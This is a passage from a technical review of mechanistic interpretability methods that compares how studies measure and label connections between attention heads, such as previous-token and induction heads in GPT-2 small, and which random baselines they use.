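Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys gave a different list, which added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns were less clear. Head 5.8, for example, attends to the word after the first "John" more than to any token except the start token, but its attention weight there is still below 0.1. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also appeared in this test, but with the opposite effect on the logit difference. A sender can help through one input of a receiver and hinder through another, so the description "0.1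 feeds the S-inhibition heads" is incomplete without the input.

### Do the roles hold on random tokens?

Wang and colleagues then checked the roles outside the task, on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. They ranked all 144 heads but did not compare the result with a random baseline. The last column gives the simplest such baseline, the share of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads that would rank as high.

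| Role tested | Heads | Rank of both heads | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token attention | 2.2, 4.11 | Top 2 | 0.0001 |
| Duplicate-token attention | 0.1, 3.0 | Top 3 | 0.0003 |
| Induction attention | 5.5, 6.9 | Top 5 | 0.001 |
| Copying the next token | 5.5, 6.9 | Top 20 | 0.018 |

The attention results are unlikely to be due to chance. However, each pair already had the same kind of attention pattern in the sentences about names. The ranks show that this pattern carries over to random tokens. That is weaker support for the label than independent evidence would be.

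Head 0.10 did not stand out in the random-token test. In ordinary text it attends strongly to the current token, but it attends from a repeated name to the name's earlier occurrence. A test using only random tokens would therefore not have identified this head as one that detects repeated names.

Wang and colleagues list further checks that they did not have time to run. They did not test whether the duplicate-token heads' query-key matrices match identical tokens, whether those heads copy positional information, or whether the induction heads' weights show key composition.

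### Induction heads that point instead of predict

This circuit uses the induction heads to signal to the S-inhibition heads that "John" is a repeat and where it first occurred, not to predict "went".

The main evidence comes from another patching experiment, in which Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had little effect. The two kinds of head therefore send much the same information to the same receivers, despite their different attention patterns.

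If the model relies on detecting repeats, it should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases. When the added sentence was about John, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model did so in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra length does not explain the errors. The result supports the account, although they concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

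The circuit's 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference when all other heads are set to their average outputs. But a search for weak points found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. Each of the four example sets that Wang and colleagues list contains at least one previous-token head and at least one head that they class as an induction head. They found the sets hard to interpret, but the circuit probably omits something that interacts with these heads.

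### How much the textbook account explains

The trace through GPT-2 small identifies senders but does not measure how much of an induction head's behaviour they explain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured this in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

The experiment used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured the absolute change in loss on each next token. When heads 1.5 and 1.6 received all their information from a different passage, the loss changed by an average of 0.702 per token. The proportion explained is defined as zero at this value.

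One of their examples is a song lyric that contains "I missed you so bad I missed you so". At the second "so", the model correctly predicts "bad". The textbook account makes a claim about each input of the induction head:

- The query needs only the embedding of the current token, "so".
- The key at "bad" needs only the output of the previous-token head, 0.0.
- The value at "bad" needs only the embedding of "bad".

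Tested separately, the claims about the query, key and value explained 48.7%, 53.3% and 64.1%. Tested together, they explained only 28.2%. The separate tests are easier to pass because each leaves the other two inputs intact.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made three changes to the account, first adding paths from the same position. When a first-layer head attends to its own position, its output is a fixed transformation of the token there, so an induction head can read the token's identity from that output as well as from the embedding. Adding these paths raised the score to 72.6% for the query and 86.2% for the value. They also changed the key paths so that all eight first-layer heads could supply information about the preceding token, but not about earlier tokens. The key score barely rose, to 55.8%. The full hypothesis now explained 48.6%.

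This change keeps the basic idea of induction, in which the head matches one token and copies another, but it adds edges from heads that would not count as previous-token heads. A diagram with a single edge from 0.0 to each induction head would omit those edges.

The small improvement for the keys suggested that tokens before the preceding one also matter. Head 0.6, for example, attends to several recent tokens, so the induction heads may match a longer phrase, such as "missed you so", instead of "so" alone. Allowing the queries and keys a context of three tokens raised their joint score from 52.5% to 59.5%, and raised the full hypothesis's score to 55.2%. Three tokens was the shortest context that performed well. The usual definition of an induction head, based on a single matching token, is too narrow for these heads.

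### Parroting

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the tokens on which their simplified version of head 1.5 did worse than the original, to find what it was still missing. Many were names that had already appeared, such as "Newport" in an article about a musician. The simplified version did better on one token, "Jazz", which came after "Newport". The original model predicted "Folk" there because the previous "Newport" was followed by "Folk".

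They proposed that head 1.5 also does something simpler than induction, which they call parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens that are likely to recur and raises their scores, whatever came before them. This requires the key at each token to contain information about that token itself, which the three-token hypothesis had left out of the keys. Adding paths that carry this information to the keys of 1.5 raised the proportion explained from 55.2% to 73.5%.

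A comparison of two kinds of token supports this explanation. Under the three-token hypothesis, the unexplained change in loss was 24% of the total after tokens where induction tends to help, and 54% on less common tokens that had already occurred in the passage. Head 1.5 also kept attending to certain names, such as "Brazil", regardless of context.

"Induction head" is therefore an accurate but incomplete label for 1.5, because the head copies tokens both by matching what came before them (induction) and without such matching (parroting). An edge into its keys may contribute to induction, parroting or both.

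Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not compare the refinements with a random baseline. Each refinement mostly adds paths, and any path that the heads use can improve the score. A suitable control would add the same number of randomly chosen paths and measure how much the proportion explained rises. Without it, the increase of 18.3 percentage points shows that the new paths matter, but not that parroting is the only good explanation for them.

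### The earlier causal scrubbing result

Researchers had already tested induction heads with causal scrubbing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call path patching a simpler special case of this method. In causal scrubbing, a researcher replaces whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other texts, then checks how much of the model's performance remains. The model in those earlier tests had the same architecture, and the same three heads had the same labels.

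| Hypothesis | Path patching | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 28.2% | 35% |
| First-layer heads also pass on the current or preceding token | 48.6% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use three tokens | 55.2% | 76% |
| Parroting by 1.5 | 73.5% | Not tested |
| Some first-layer heads act as if they always attend to the current token | Not tested | 86% |

The hypotheses in each row are similar but not identical. For example, the textbook account in the scrubbing work also required head 0.0 to pass on only the preceding token, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues let it use any earlier token.

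The scrubbing scores are higher partly because of how the researchers measured them. They used only positions after tokens where induction usually helps, which leaves out much of the parroting. They also averaged the loss before comparing it with the original, which lets opposite effects cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported results for the same selection of tokens, and their numbers imply that the three-token hypothesis explains 76% there too. The match may be partly luck, because they probably used a different baseline. Their figures for the full data in that comparison imply 44% instead of the 55.2% they report elsewhere.

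Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to earlier copies of the current token, as duplicate-token heads do. But in this model, a first-layer head's values contain no positional information, so attending to an earlier copy gives the same output as attending to the current token. The last hypothesis in the table treats these heads as if they always attended to their own position, which raises the score for the queries from 87% to 97%. These heads mainly supply the induction heads with the identity of the current token, not a signal that it has occurred before.

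The previous-token label is also approximate. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up separate tokens, head 0.0 skips from "ve" back to "I". It also tends to look two tokens back after "a" or "an". Allowing for a few such exceptions raised the overall score from 86% to 89%. This work had no random baseline either.

### The same heads in other tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether the heads in the name task also serve other tasks. They first found the same kind of circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They then traced a second task, in which the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and has to name the colour of one object.

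Tracing back from the heads that copy the answer again led to heads that detect a repeat, here the second mention of the object. Path patching into the values of the heads in between identified duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3. Merullo and colleagues confirmed these roles on repeated random tokens. The model uses the repeat in opposite ways in the two tasks, avoiding a repeated name in one and using a repeated object to find the colour to copy in the other.

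Merullo and colleagues count 29 and 28 heads in the circuits for the two tasks. The circuits share 25 heads, or 78% of the 32 that appear in either one. The paper does not compare this overlap with random sets of heads, but two random sets of those sizes would share about two. Clustering in certain layers probably raises the number expected by chance, but 25 is still a large overlap.

Completing a range of years, such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17", is an unrelated task that uses 18 components, including three from the name task and four from the colour task. All three tasks share three induction heads. In the year task, those heads pass the earlier year to MLPs that make the numerical comparison. An induction label can therefore apply in a new task without showing what later components do with the head's output.

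Merullo and colleagues ran one random-head control, for three intermediate heads but not for the duplicate-token or induction heads. When they blocked the intermediate heads from attending to the question, accuracy on the colour task fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to what guessing among three colours would give. When they blocked three random heads from the same layers instead, accuracy averaged 49.9% over three draws. This supports the role of the intermediate heads, but they did not test the edges into those heads against chance.

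### A small model trained only on the name task

The name task does not require all these edges. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version with six names and 60 possible sequences. A one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly, with no edges between heads. One head attends to both original names, and the other helps separate the right name from the wrong one. A one-layer model with a single head could only narrow the answer down to the two names.

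A second model had two layers with one head each, so the later head could use the output of the earlier one. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from each input of the second head in turn:

| Input altered | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query | About 100% |
| Value | 93.33% |
| Key | 26.67% |

The query and value edges mattered most in the tiny model, whereas in GPT-2 small the previous-token heads act through the induction heads' keys. The two results are compatible because the tiny model does not have separate previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. They show that the task alone does not determine which edges a model will use.

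Path patching uses a counterfactual text, but Adhikari subtracted an output, which may do more than remove information. A model that could no longer tell which name was repeated, and chose one of the two at random, would be right about half the time. A fall of about 100% means the model was almost always wrong, so the altered input probably misled it. Adhikari reports no random control for these three results.

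### Pairs of heads in deductive reasoning

The most recent of these studies applies patching between heads to much larger models. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) gave four language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, lists of facts and rules to reason from. A rule might be that facts F and K together imply E. At each step, the model must select which facts and which rule to use next.

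They first patched heads individually to find those that read the facts and rules and those that make each choice. In Llama, restoring one head's output raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points. For each task role they kept the five heads with the largest effects and measured the connections between pairs of heads as follows:

1. Run the model on the intact prompt, but give the sender its output from an altered prompt.
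2. Record how the receiver's output changes.
3. Insert the changed output into another run on the intact prompt and measure the probability of the right token.

In Llama, for instance, 11.12 and 12.3 pass information about a rule's conditions to 19.12, which helps to match those conditions with known facts.

These pair scores are less specific than those in GPT-2 small. Nguyen and colleagues' formula lets heads between the sender and receiver respond to the change, so the effect may include indirect routes. They also patch the receiver's whole output, which doesn't show whether the information entered through its query, key or value. The labels describe jobs within the task, such as "read rule", so they can't be compared directly with duplicate-token or induction labels, even though the model must find repeated symbols to match facts to rules.

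Nguyen and colleagues used a random control only in their head-removal experiments. Removing the selected heads, about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps to nearly zero, while removing 3% of heads at random left it far higher. They drew only three random sets, so the p-value could not fall below 0.25 even if the selected heads were perfectly separated from the random ones. They report no random baseline for the pair scores. For each circuit they present the ten strongest connections among heads already selected for their large effects, so being in the top ten is weak evidence on its own.

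## Turning a measured edge into a labelled edge

Path patching measures the size of an edge's effect but does not identify the edge's role. If patching the key edge from head 4.11 to head 5.5 lowers the logit difference, a researcher still has to decide what kind of edge it is. There are three rules for deciding this, and they do not all give the same label.

| Rule | What the researcher looks at | Label for the key edge from 4.11 to 5.5 |
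|---|---|---|
| Sender rule | Where the sender attends | Previous-token |
| Receiver rule | Where the receiver attends | Induction |
| Attention-change rule | Which of the receiver's attention weights change after patching | Induction |

Both labels are accurate. But five edges labelled "previous-token" in one study could be the same five labelled "induction" in another, so researchers have to state their labelling rule.

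The sender rule is useful when several kinds of sender feed the same receivers. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in a hidden token using the text on both sides. Some first-layer heads attend from the hidden token to its left neighbour and others to its right neighbour, and both kinds feed induction heads in the next layer. The receiver rule would give all these edges the same label, while the sender rule separates them. The difference is real, because removing either kind of sender shifts the prediction towards the token that the other pathway promotes.

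However, the sender and receiver rules label heads rather than edges. The sender rule gives all 252 outgoing edges of 4.11 the same label, even where the receiver does not use the previous token. The receiver rule does the same for all 180 incoming edges of 5.5.

Under both rules, any disagreement about the heads' labels also carries over to the edges. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) assigns a role only if a head gives the relevant position at least 30 times the attention it would get from an even spread, so no head can qualify on a text of 30 tokens or fewer. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) rechecks the labels that Wang and colleagues gave to heads in GPT-2 small. All three previous-token heads it takes from them (2.2, 2.9 and 4.11) keep their label, but only two of the four induction heads do. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 lose theirs,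 so every edge into them loses its induction label too.

The attention-change rule labels the edge itself. After patching, the researcher measures how much the receiver's attention has changed at four positions: the previous token, the earlier duplicate, the token after the duplicate and the first token. The edge is labelled by the position that loses the most attention. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies similar reasoning inside a head. Removing a few components of head 4.11's query and key weights, some of which respond to names, suppresses its attention from "went" to "John". This links those components to the previous-token pattern.

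This rule cannot label value edges, because they don't change the attention weights. The choice of positions to patch can also determine the label in advance. Wang and colleagues patch the keys at "went", which can directly change only the score for "went", so any loss of attention has to start at the induction position. Other labels are possible only if the researcher patches the keys at every position.

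### Splitting an attention score among its senders

With the layer normalisation scale held fixed, the query and the key are both sums over what earlier components wrote, so a head's score at position $i$ for position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_s \sum_{s'} \Delta_s(i)^\top\, W_{QK}\, \Delta_{s'}(j)$$

With the query fixed, the score splits exactly into one term, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, \Delta_{s'}(j)$, for each sender that wrote at position $j$. Here the token and position vectors count as senders, and the formula again leaves out biases and the constant divisor. These terms are the key contributions. Fixing the key instead gives the query contributions. Each set adds up to the whole score, so adding the two sets together would count it twice.

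The softmax function responds only to differences between scores. Adding the same amount $b$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^b$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{a_j+b}}{\sum_k e^{a_k+b}} = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

In this invented example, an induction head can attend to "went" or the first token, and three sender heads contribute to the scores for these tokens. Head P is a previous-token head, head U contributes equally to both scores, and head F contributes more to the first token's score.

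| Sender | Score for "went" | Score for the first token | Difference | Attention on "went" without this sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.27 |
| U | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.88 |
| F | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 |
| All three | 7 | 5 | 2 | |

With all three senders, "went" receives 0.88 of the attention. U contributes most to the score for "went", so a ranking by raw contributions would put it first, even though removing U does not change the attention. The researcher can correct the ranking by subtracting each sender's average contribution over the candidate tokens, which leaves 1.5 for P, 0 for U and −0.5 for F on "went".

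This cancellation happens in GPT-2. The key bias adds the same vector to every key, which shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount and so has no effect on attention. The query bias does not cancel, because its dot product with each key is different.

### Edges into a sink

Attention to the first token can rise after patching even if the edge never affected that token's score. In the earlier six-token example, patching the key edge into the induction head lowered B's score from 4 to 1. The start marker's score stayed at 2, but its attention weight rose from 0.11 to 0.52 because it received much of the attention B lost. The edge had increased attention to B, but someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that it suppresses attention to the start marker.

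For a key edge, a researcher can use the scores before softmax to tell whether the edge raised one token's score or lowered the others, because only the scores at the patched positions can change. A query edge can change every score at once. Raising the first token's score by 2 has the same effect on attention as lowering all the others by 2, so a researcher can establish only that the edge favours the first token relative to the rest.

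Path patching detects only what differs between the two texts, so it can also miss edges at the first position. If both texts begin with "When", patching a key edge there has no effect, even if the edge supplies much of what makes the token an attention sink. Measuring such an edge requires removing the sender's contribution or using a counterfactual text with a different first token.

A fairer test of a sink edge uses positions where the receiver has nothing to match, such as the random tokens in the training task of Varre and colleagues. If patching an edge lowers the first token's relative score at those positions, the edge helps to hold attention on the first token. In that task, sinks almost disappeared when the loss covered only the last token. The loss then no longer rewarded evenly spread predictions at the random tokens, which suggests that sinks help an induction head avoid disturbing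 those predictions.

### Tracing one attention decision

Nearly every earlier head contributes something to a given attention score, so the exact split has too many small terms to show which senders matter. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, reduce this noise in GPT-2 small. They say that a head "fires" when it puts more than half its attention on one token, and they trace each firing as follows:

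1. Use singular value decomposition to split the receiver's query-key matrix into 64 parts. Each part compares one direction in the query position's stream with one in the key position's stream, and the 64 results add up to the score.
2. Discard the largest set of parts whose results sum to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer remain, and often only two or three.
3. Measure how strongly each earlier head's output points along the remaining directions.
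4. Keep the smallest set of senders that supplies at least 70% of the total.
5. Repeat from each of those senders if it fires, and stop at any head that attends to the first token.

Head 4.11 mainly uses one part when it attends to the previous token, while head 3.0 uses many because it has to compare whole tokens to detect duplicates. When these heads do not fire on a token, an entirely different small set of parts accounts for the low score. A trace made only from firings therefore misses some of what controls a head, and stopping the trace at the first token excludes all sink edges.

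Franco and Crovella traced 256 sentences from the Mary and John task, starting from the three name movers. The edges that appeared in more than 170 sentences connect 21 heads. The trace could have reached 16 of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and 11 of those are among the 21. Franco and Crovella give no chance level for this overlap. Without the three starting heads, 8 of the remaining 18 are in the circuit, whereas 18 heads chosen at random from the layers the trace could reach would include about two.

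Removing the part of the sender's output that lies along the selected directions lowered the logit difference for almost all the edges tested, and doubling that part raised it. The control used the same number of the receiver's other directions, chosen at random. It tests the choice of directions but not the choice of sender, because the sender and receiver stay the same. For some edges into name mover 9.6, removal lowered the head's attention but improved the logit difference, so a label based on the change in attention does not show whether an edge helps the model's answer.

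Later work addresses two gaps in the method. The trace omitted MLPs, but *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) includes MLPs and token embeddings as senders. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) explains why the directions from step 1 should correspond to features. It proves that when a simplified head is trained to respond to one pair of features, its query-key matrix ends up with a single part. The directions of that part match the two features exactly if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximately if the features overlap only a little.

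### Queries, keys and values

An edge label should also include the receiver's input through which the sender acts. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, which starts from a prediction or a chosen head and divides the credit among earlier components. It repeats this back to the input tokens, following queries, keys, values and MLPs, and needs only one run of the model.

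They tested it on 100 Mary and John prompts in GPT-2 small. For each receiver, they ranked the heads above the first layer by credit and recorded the best rank of any head with the expected role.

| Receiver and input | Sender role | Median best rank | How often found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, query | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition heads, value | Duplicate-token | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition heads, value | Induction | 2 | 96% |
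| Induction heads, key | Previous-token | 3 | 98% |
| Induction heads, query | Duplicate-token | 1 | 100% |

The first four rows agree with Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the last row does not, because Wang and colleagues found no significant senders into the induction heads' queries when they used path patching.

Chen and colleagues report no random-head baseline, but a rough one can be calculated. A receiver in layer 5 has 48 possible senders in layers 1 to 4. If these were ranked at random, the top three would include at least one previous-token head 12% of the time if there are two such heads, or 18% if there are three. Head 3.0, the only duplicate-token head above the first layer, would rank first 2% of the time. By this measure, the unexpected query edge is less likely to arise by chance than the textbook key edge.

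That may be an artefact of how UNPACK assigns credit. As it works backwards, it divides up the raw score of the attended token, so a sender like U, which raises all scores equally, still gets credit. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that early heads can accumulate credit because many paths run through them. Patching 3.0's query edge and measuring the change in the induction heads' attention would help show whether the result is an artefact.

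UNPACK also has a sender score, the standard deviation of a sender's contributions across tokens, which ignores any contribution that is the same for every token. In the invented example, the score is 1.5 for P, 0 for U and 0.5 for F. Chen and colleagues tested it on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They subtracted one component's output from the input to all later attention layers and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between the score and this damage averaged 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the model. This result supports using the score to measure a sender's total influence on attention, but the experiment did not test any single edge or label.

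The other Pythia results are about tokens rather than heads. In the models with at least 410 million parameters, the right name received the most credit on every prompt. In all five models, the first mention of the repeated name received more credit for predicting that name than the second mention did. GPT-2 small shows the same pattern. Its second mention received 7.3% of the credit, compared with 23.9% for the name in the same position in control prompts with three different names. This is consistent with a circuit that detects the duplicate, but it doesn't identify any edges in the Pythia models.

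Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide up a different quantity. They process two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", separately and use the difference between them to find a direction $g$ that matters to the receiver's query, key or value. If $d_s$ is the change in sender $s$'s output between two contrasting prompts, the sender's share for that input is

$$R_s = \frac{d_s \cdot g}{\sum_{s'} d_{s'} \cdot g}$$

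The shares sum to one, although a single share can be negative or exceed one when senders have opposing effects. To weight the three inputs, Saurez and colleagues run the receiver with every combination of original and altered queries, keys and values. They then average the difference each input makes, which gives its Shapley value. At the last token of the Mary and John task, the name movers depend mainly on their queries and the S-inhibition heads mainly on their keys. Wang and colleagues had concentrated on the S-inhibition heads' values.

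These shares measure how much a sender helps distinguish two answers, not which token the receiver attends to most, so they cannot be used to assign an attention-change label. Saurez and colleagues also ignore layer normalisation and consider only the final position, which excludes the key edge from 4.11 to 5.5. They compare their circuits with circuits from gradient-based methods, not with random circuits. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, their circuit's distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.06, compared with 0.03 for the gradient-based methods.

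### Labelling paths by the text that needs them

Chen, Yang and colleagues (*Skill Path*, 2026) label chains of components in GPT-2 small by the kind of text on which the model needs them. They prune the model to a circuit for each small batch of texts that call for a skill, such as induction. They then do the same for two altered versions of each text, one meant to isolate the effect of the background and the other the effect of the last token alone. They assign a path to the skill if it often survives on the original text but on neither altered version. This method found 325 previous-token paths and 466 induction paths.

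As a baseline, they removed random paths from the circuit and measured how often the output stayed the same:

| Paths removed | Previous-token texts | Induction texts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random paths | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 325 previous-token paths | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 466 induction paths | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing random paths changes most outputs, but removing the labelled paths does more damage. The results do not distinguish between the two labels, because removing the induction paths ruins the previous-token texts as thoroughly as removing the previous-token paths does.

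The labels also overlap. Of the edges in the induction paths, 74% also appear in the previous-token paths, up from 19% before the comparison with altered texts. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that induction builds on the previous-token skill. They contrast it with the task of completing a range of years, which they assume involves no induction, where only 13% of the edges appear in the induction paths. That assumption is doubtful, since Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium uses three induction heads in the same task. Chen and colleagues do not report how much two random sets of paths would overlap.

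### Shuffling senders and receivers

A few edges from previous-token heads to induction heads may appear among a study's results by chance. A researcher can estimate how many by shuffling the pairs:

1. Label the heads before measuring any edges.
2. Group the edges that passed the patching test by the layers of their sender and receiver.
3. Within each group, reassign the receivers to the senders at random, without giving any pair two edges.
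4. Count the edges that now run from a previous-token head to an induction head.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the counts with the real one.

Grouping by layer is necessary because GPT-2 small's previous-token heads are in layers 2 and 4 and its induction heads are in layers 5 and 6. Any method that favours edges between those layers would connect the two roles more often. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses layer-matched random heads, and shuffling pairs extends that baseline to both ends of an edge.

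Suppose that a study finds ten key edges between each of these pairs of layers. Using Wang and colleagues' labels (2.2, 2.9 and 4.11 as previous-token heads, and 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 as induction heads), ten pairs drawn at random would give:

| Layers | Pairs with the right roles, out of 144 | Expected among ten edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 6 | 0.42 |
| 2 to 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 4 to 5 | 3 | 0.21 |
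| 4 to 6 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Total | 12 | 0.83 |

A random draw of 40 edges would include at least one previous-token-to-induction edge 58% of the time, at least two 20% of the time and at least three 4.4% of the time. A single edge of this kind in a diagram of this size is therefore no evidence of a pattern. The expected number halves to 0.42 if heads 5.8 and 5.9 are not labelled as induction heads.

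Drawing pairs at random ignores that some heads have many edges. Suppose that ten receivers in layer 5, including the three induction heads, each get one edge from layer 4, and that 4.11 sends four of the ten. Shuffling the receivers would connect 4.11 to 1.2 induction heads on average, compared with 0.21 for random pairs. Shuffling is the better baseline because it preserves the number of edges that 4.11 sends.

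Shuffling existing results works for the sender and receiver rules but not for the attention-change rule, because a reassigned pair has no measured change in attention until the researcher patches it. For the key edge from 4.11 to 5.5, the researcher would have to patch the other 143 pairs between layers 4 and 5 and count how many reduce the receiver's attention to the token after the duplicate by at least as much.

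## Evidence from the weights alone

Patching every edge takes many runs of the model, and each result depends on the chosen texts. A score computed from the weights avoids both problems. Wang scores all 28,512 edges between the heads of GPT-2 small in about 0.1 seconds, without running the model on any text. But such a score describes what one head could pass to another, not what it does pass.

### The composition score

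Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score in 2021 and applied it to a few heads in small attention-only models. Let $W$ be the matrix that determines what the sender writes, and $R$ the matrix through which the receiver reads. The score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product $RW$ describes what is left of the sender's output once the receiver has read it. Dividing by the two norms removes the overall size of the weights, so $C$ always lies between 0 and 1.

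| Edge | Sender's matrix $W$ | Receiver's matrix $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $W_{OV}^{s}$ | $(W_{QK}^{r})^\top$ |
| Key | $W_{OV}^{s}$ | $W_{QK}^{r}$ |
| Value | $W_{OV}^{s}$ | $W_{OV}^{r}$ |

For a key edge, $RW$ is the product whose eigenvalues Elhage and colleagues examined to see whether tokens match themselves. The composition score measures only the size of this product, not which tokens it matches.

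The receiver's matrix for a key edge is $W_{QK}$ rather than $W_K$ alone. Wang explains that a head may have a key direction that none of its queries match, and that information arriving along that direction should not count because it cannot change the attention scores. He leaves out the combined route, where a sender acts on the query and the key at once, because he proves that its score can never exceed the score for either single route.

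### From one direction to many

The simplest case is a sender that can write only along one direction $a$ and a receiver that can read only along one direction $v$. Their matrices then have rank one, $W = ab^\top$ and $R = uv^\top$, where $b$ is the direction the sender reads and $u$ is the direction of the receiver's result. The product is $RW = (v\cdot a)\,ub^\top$, so

$$C = \frac{|v\cdot a|\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \frac{|v\cdot a|}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert} = |\cos\theta|$$

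where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $v$. The score is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A head in GPT-2 small uses 64 directions of different strengths. Let $p_k$ be the share of the receiver's total squared strength on its $k$-th direction, and $q_\ell$ the same for the sender. Then $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines:

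$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Suppose directions 1, 2 and 3 are perpendicular, and a receiver has 90% of its squared strength on direction 1 and 10% on direction 2. A sender with 80% of its squared strength on direction 1 and 20% on direction 3 gets $C^2 = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, so $C \approx 0.85$. A sender with 20% on direction 1 and 80% on direction 3 writes to the same two directions but gets only $C \approx 0.42$.

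Heads that spread their strength across many directions cannot score high, even when they overlap completely. If a sender and a receiver used exactly the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, $C^2$ would be 1/64 and $C$ would be 0.125.

### The chance level

To find out what chance would give, Wang imagines rotating one head's directions at random while keeping their strengths. The squared components of a unit vector in $d$ dimensions sum to one, so after a random rotation each squared cosine averages $1/d$. A weighted average of such terms also averages $1/d$, whatever the strengths:

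$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The chance level of $C$ depends on $d$. It is about 0.036 in GPT-2 small ($d = 768$) and about 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B ($d = 4{,}096$). A score of 0.030 is therefore below chance in the first model and almost twice chance in the second.

The spread around this average does depend on the strengths:

$$\text{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \tfrac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \tfrac1d\Big)$$

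Chance scores have a very narrow spread for heads that use many directions. For one pair in GPT-2 small, 4.7 and 8.10, Wang's figures imply that a score of 0.037 is two standard deviations above the chance level of 0.036. The pair's real score is only $C \approx 0.043$, yet it is 15.7 standard deviations above chance.

### Nearly every pair of heads differs from chance

Wang applied this baseline to seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, and GPT-Neo-125M. For some of these models, the table gives the share of edges at least two standard deviations above chance and the share at least two below.

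| Model | Key: above / below | Query: above / below | Value: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In the untrained models, 2% to 3% of edges are beyond the limit on either side, as the theory predicts. In the trained GPT-2 small, 89% of key edges are beyond it. Many of those are below chance, meaning the receiver reads along directions closer to perpendicular to the sender's than random directions would be. In all seven models, value edges are more often below chance than above it, and Wang does not explain why.

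Beating chance is too weak a test for drawing an edge. Averaged over the three inputs, 47% of the edges in GPT-2 small pass it, which would put about 13,400 edges in the diagram. The null hypothesis is that the two heads have unrelated directions, and training makes that false for most pairs, whatever their roles. For example, heads in every layer read the directions of the token embeddings more than chance would predict, so a sender that writes along those directions will beat chance with many receivers.

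### A baseline fitted to similar edges

Wang's second baseline asks which edges stand out among trained edges of the same kind. He groups the edges by input (query, key or value) and by the number of layers between sender and receiver, which gives 33 groups. He then measures how far each edge lies from the middle of its group:

$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the group's scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed.

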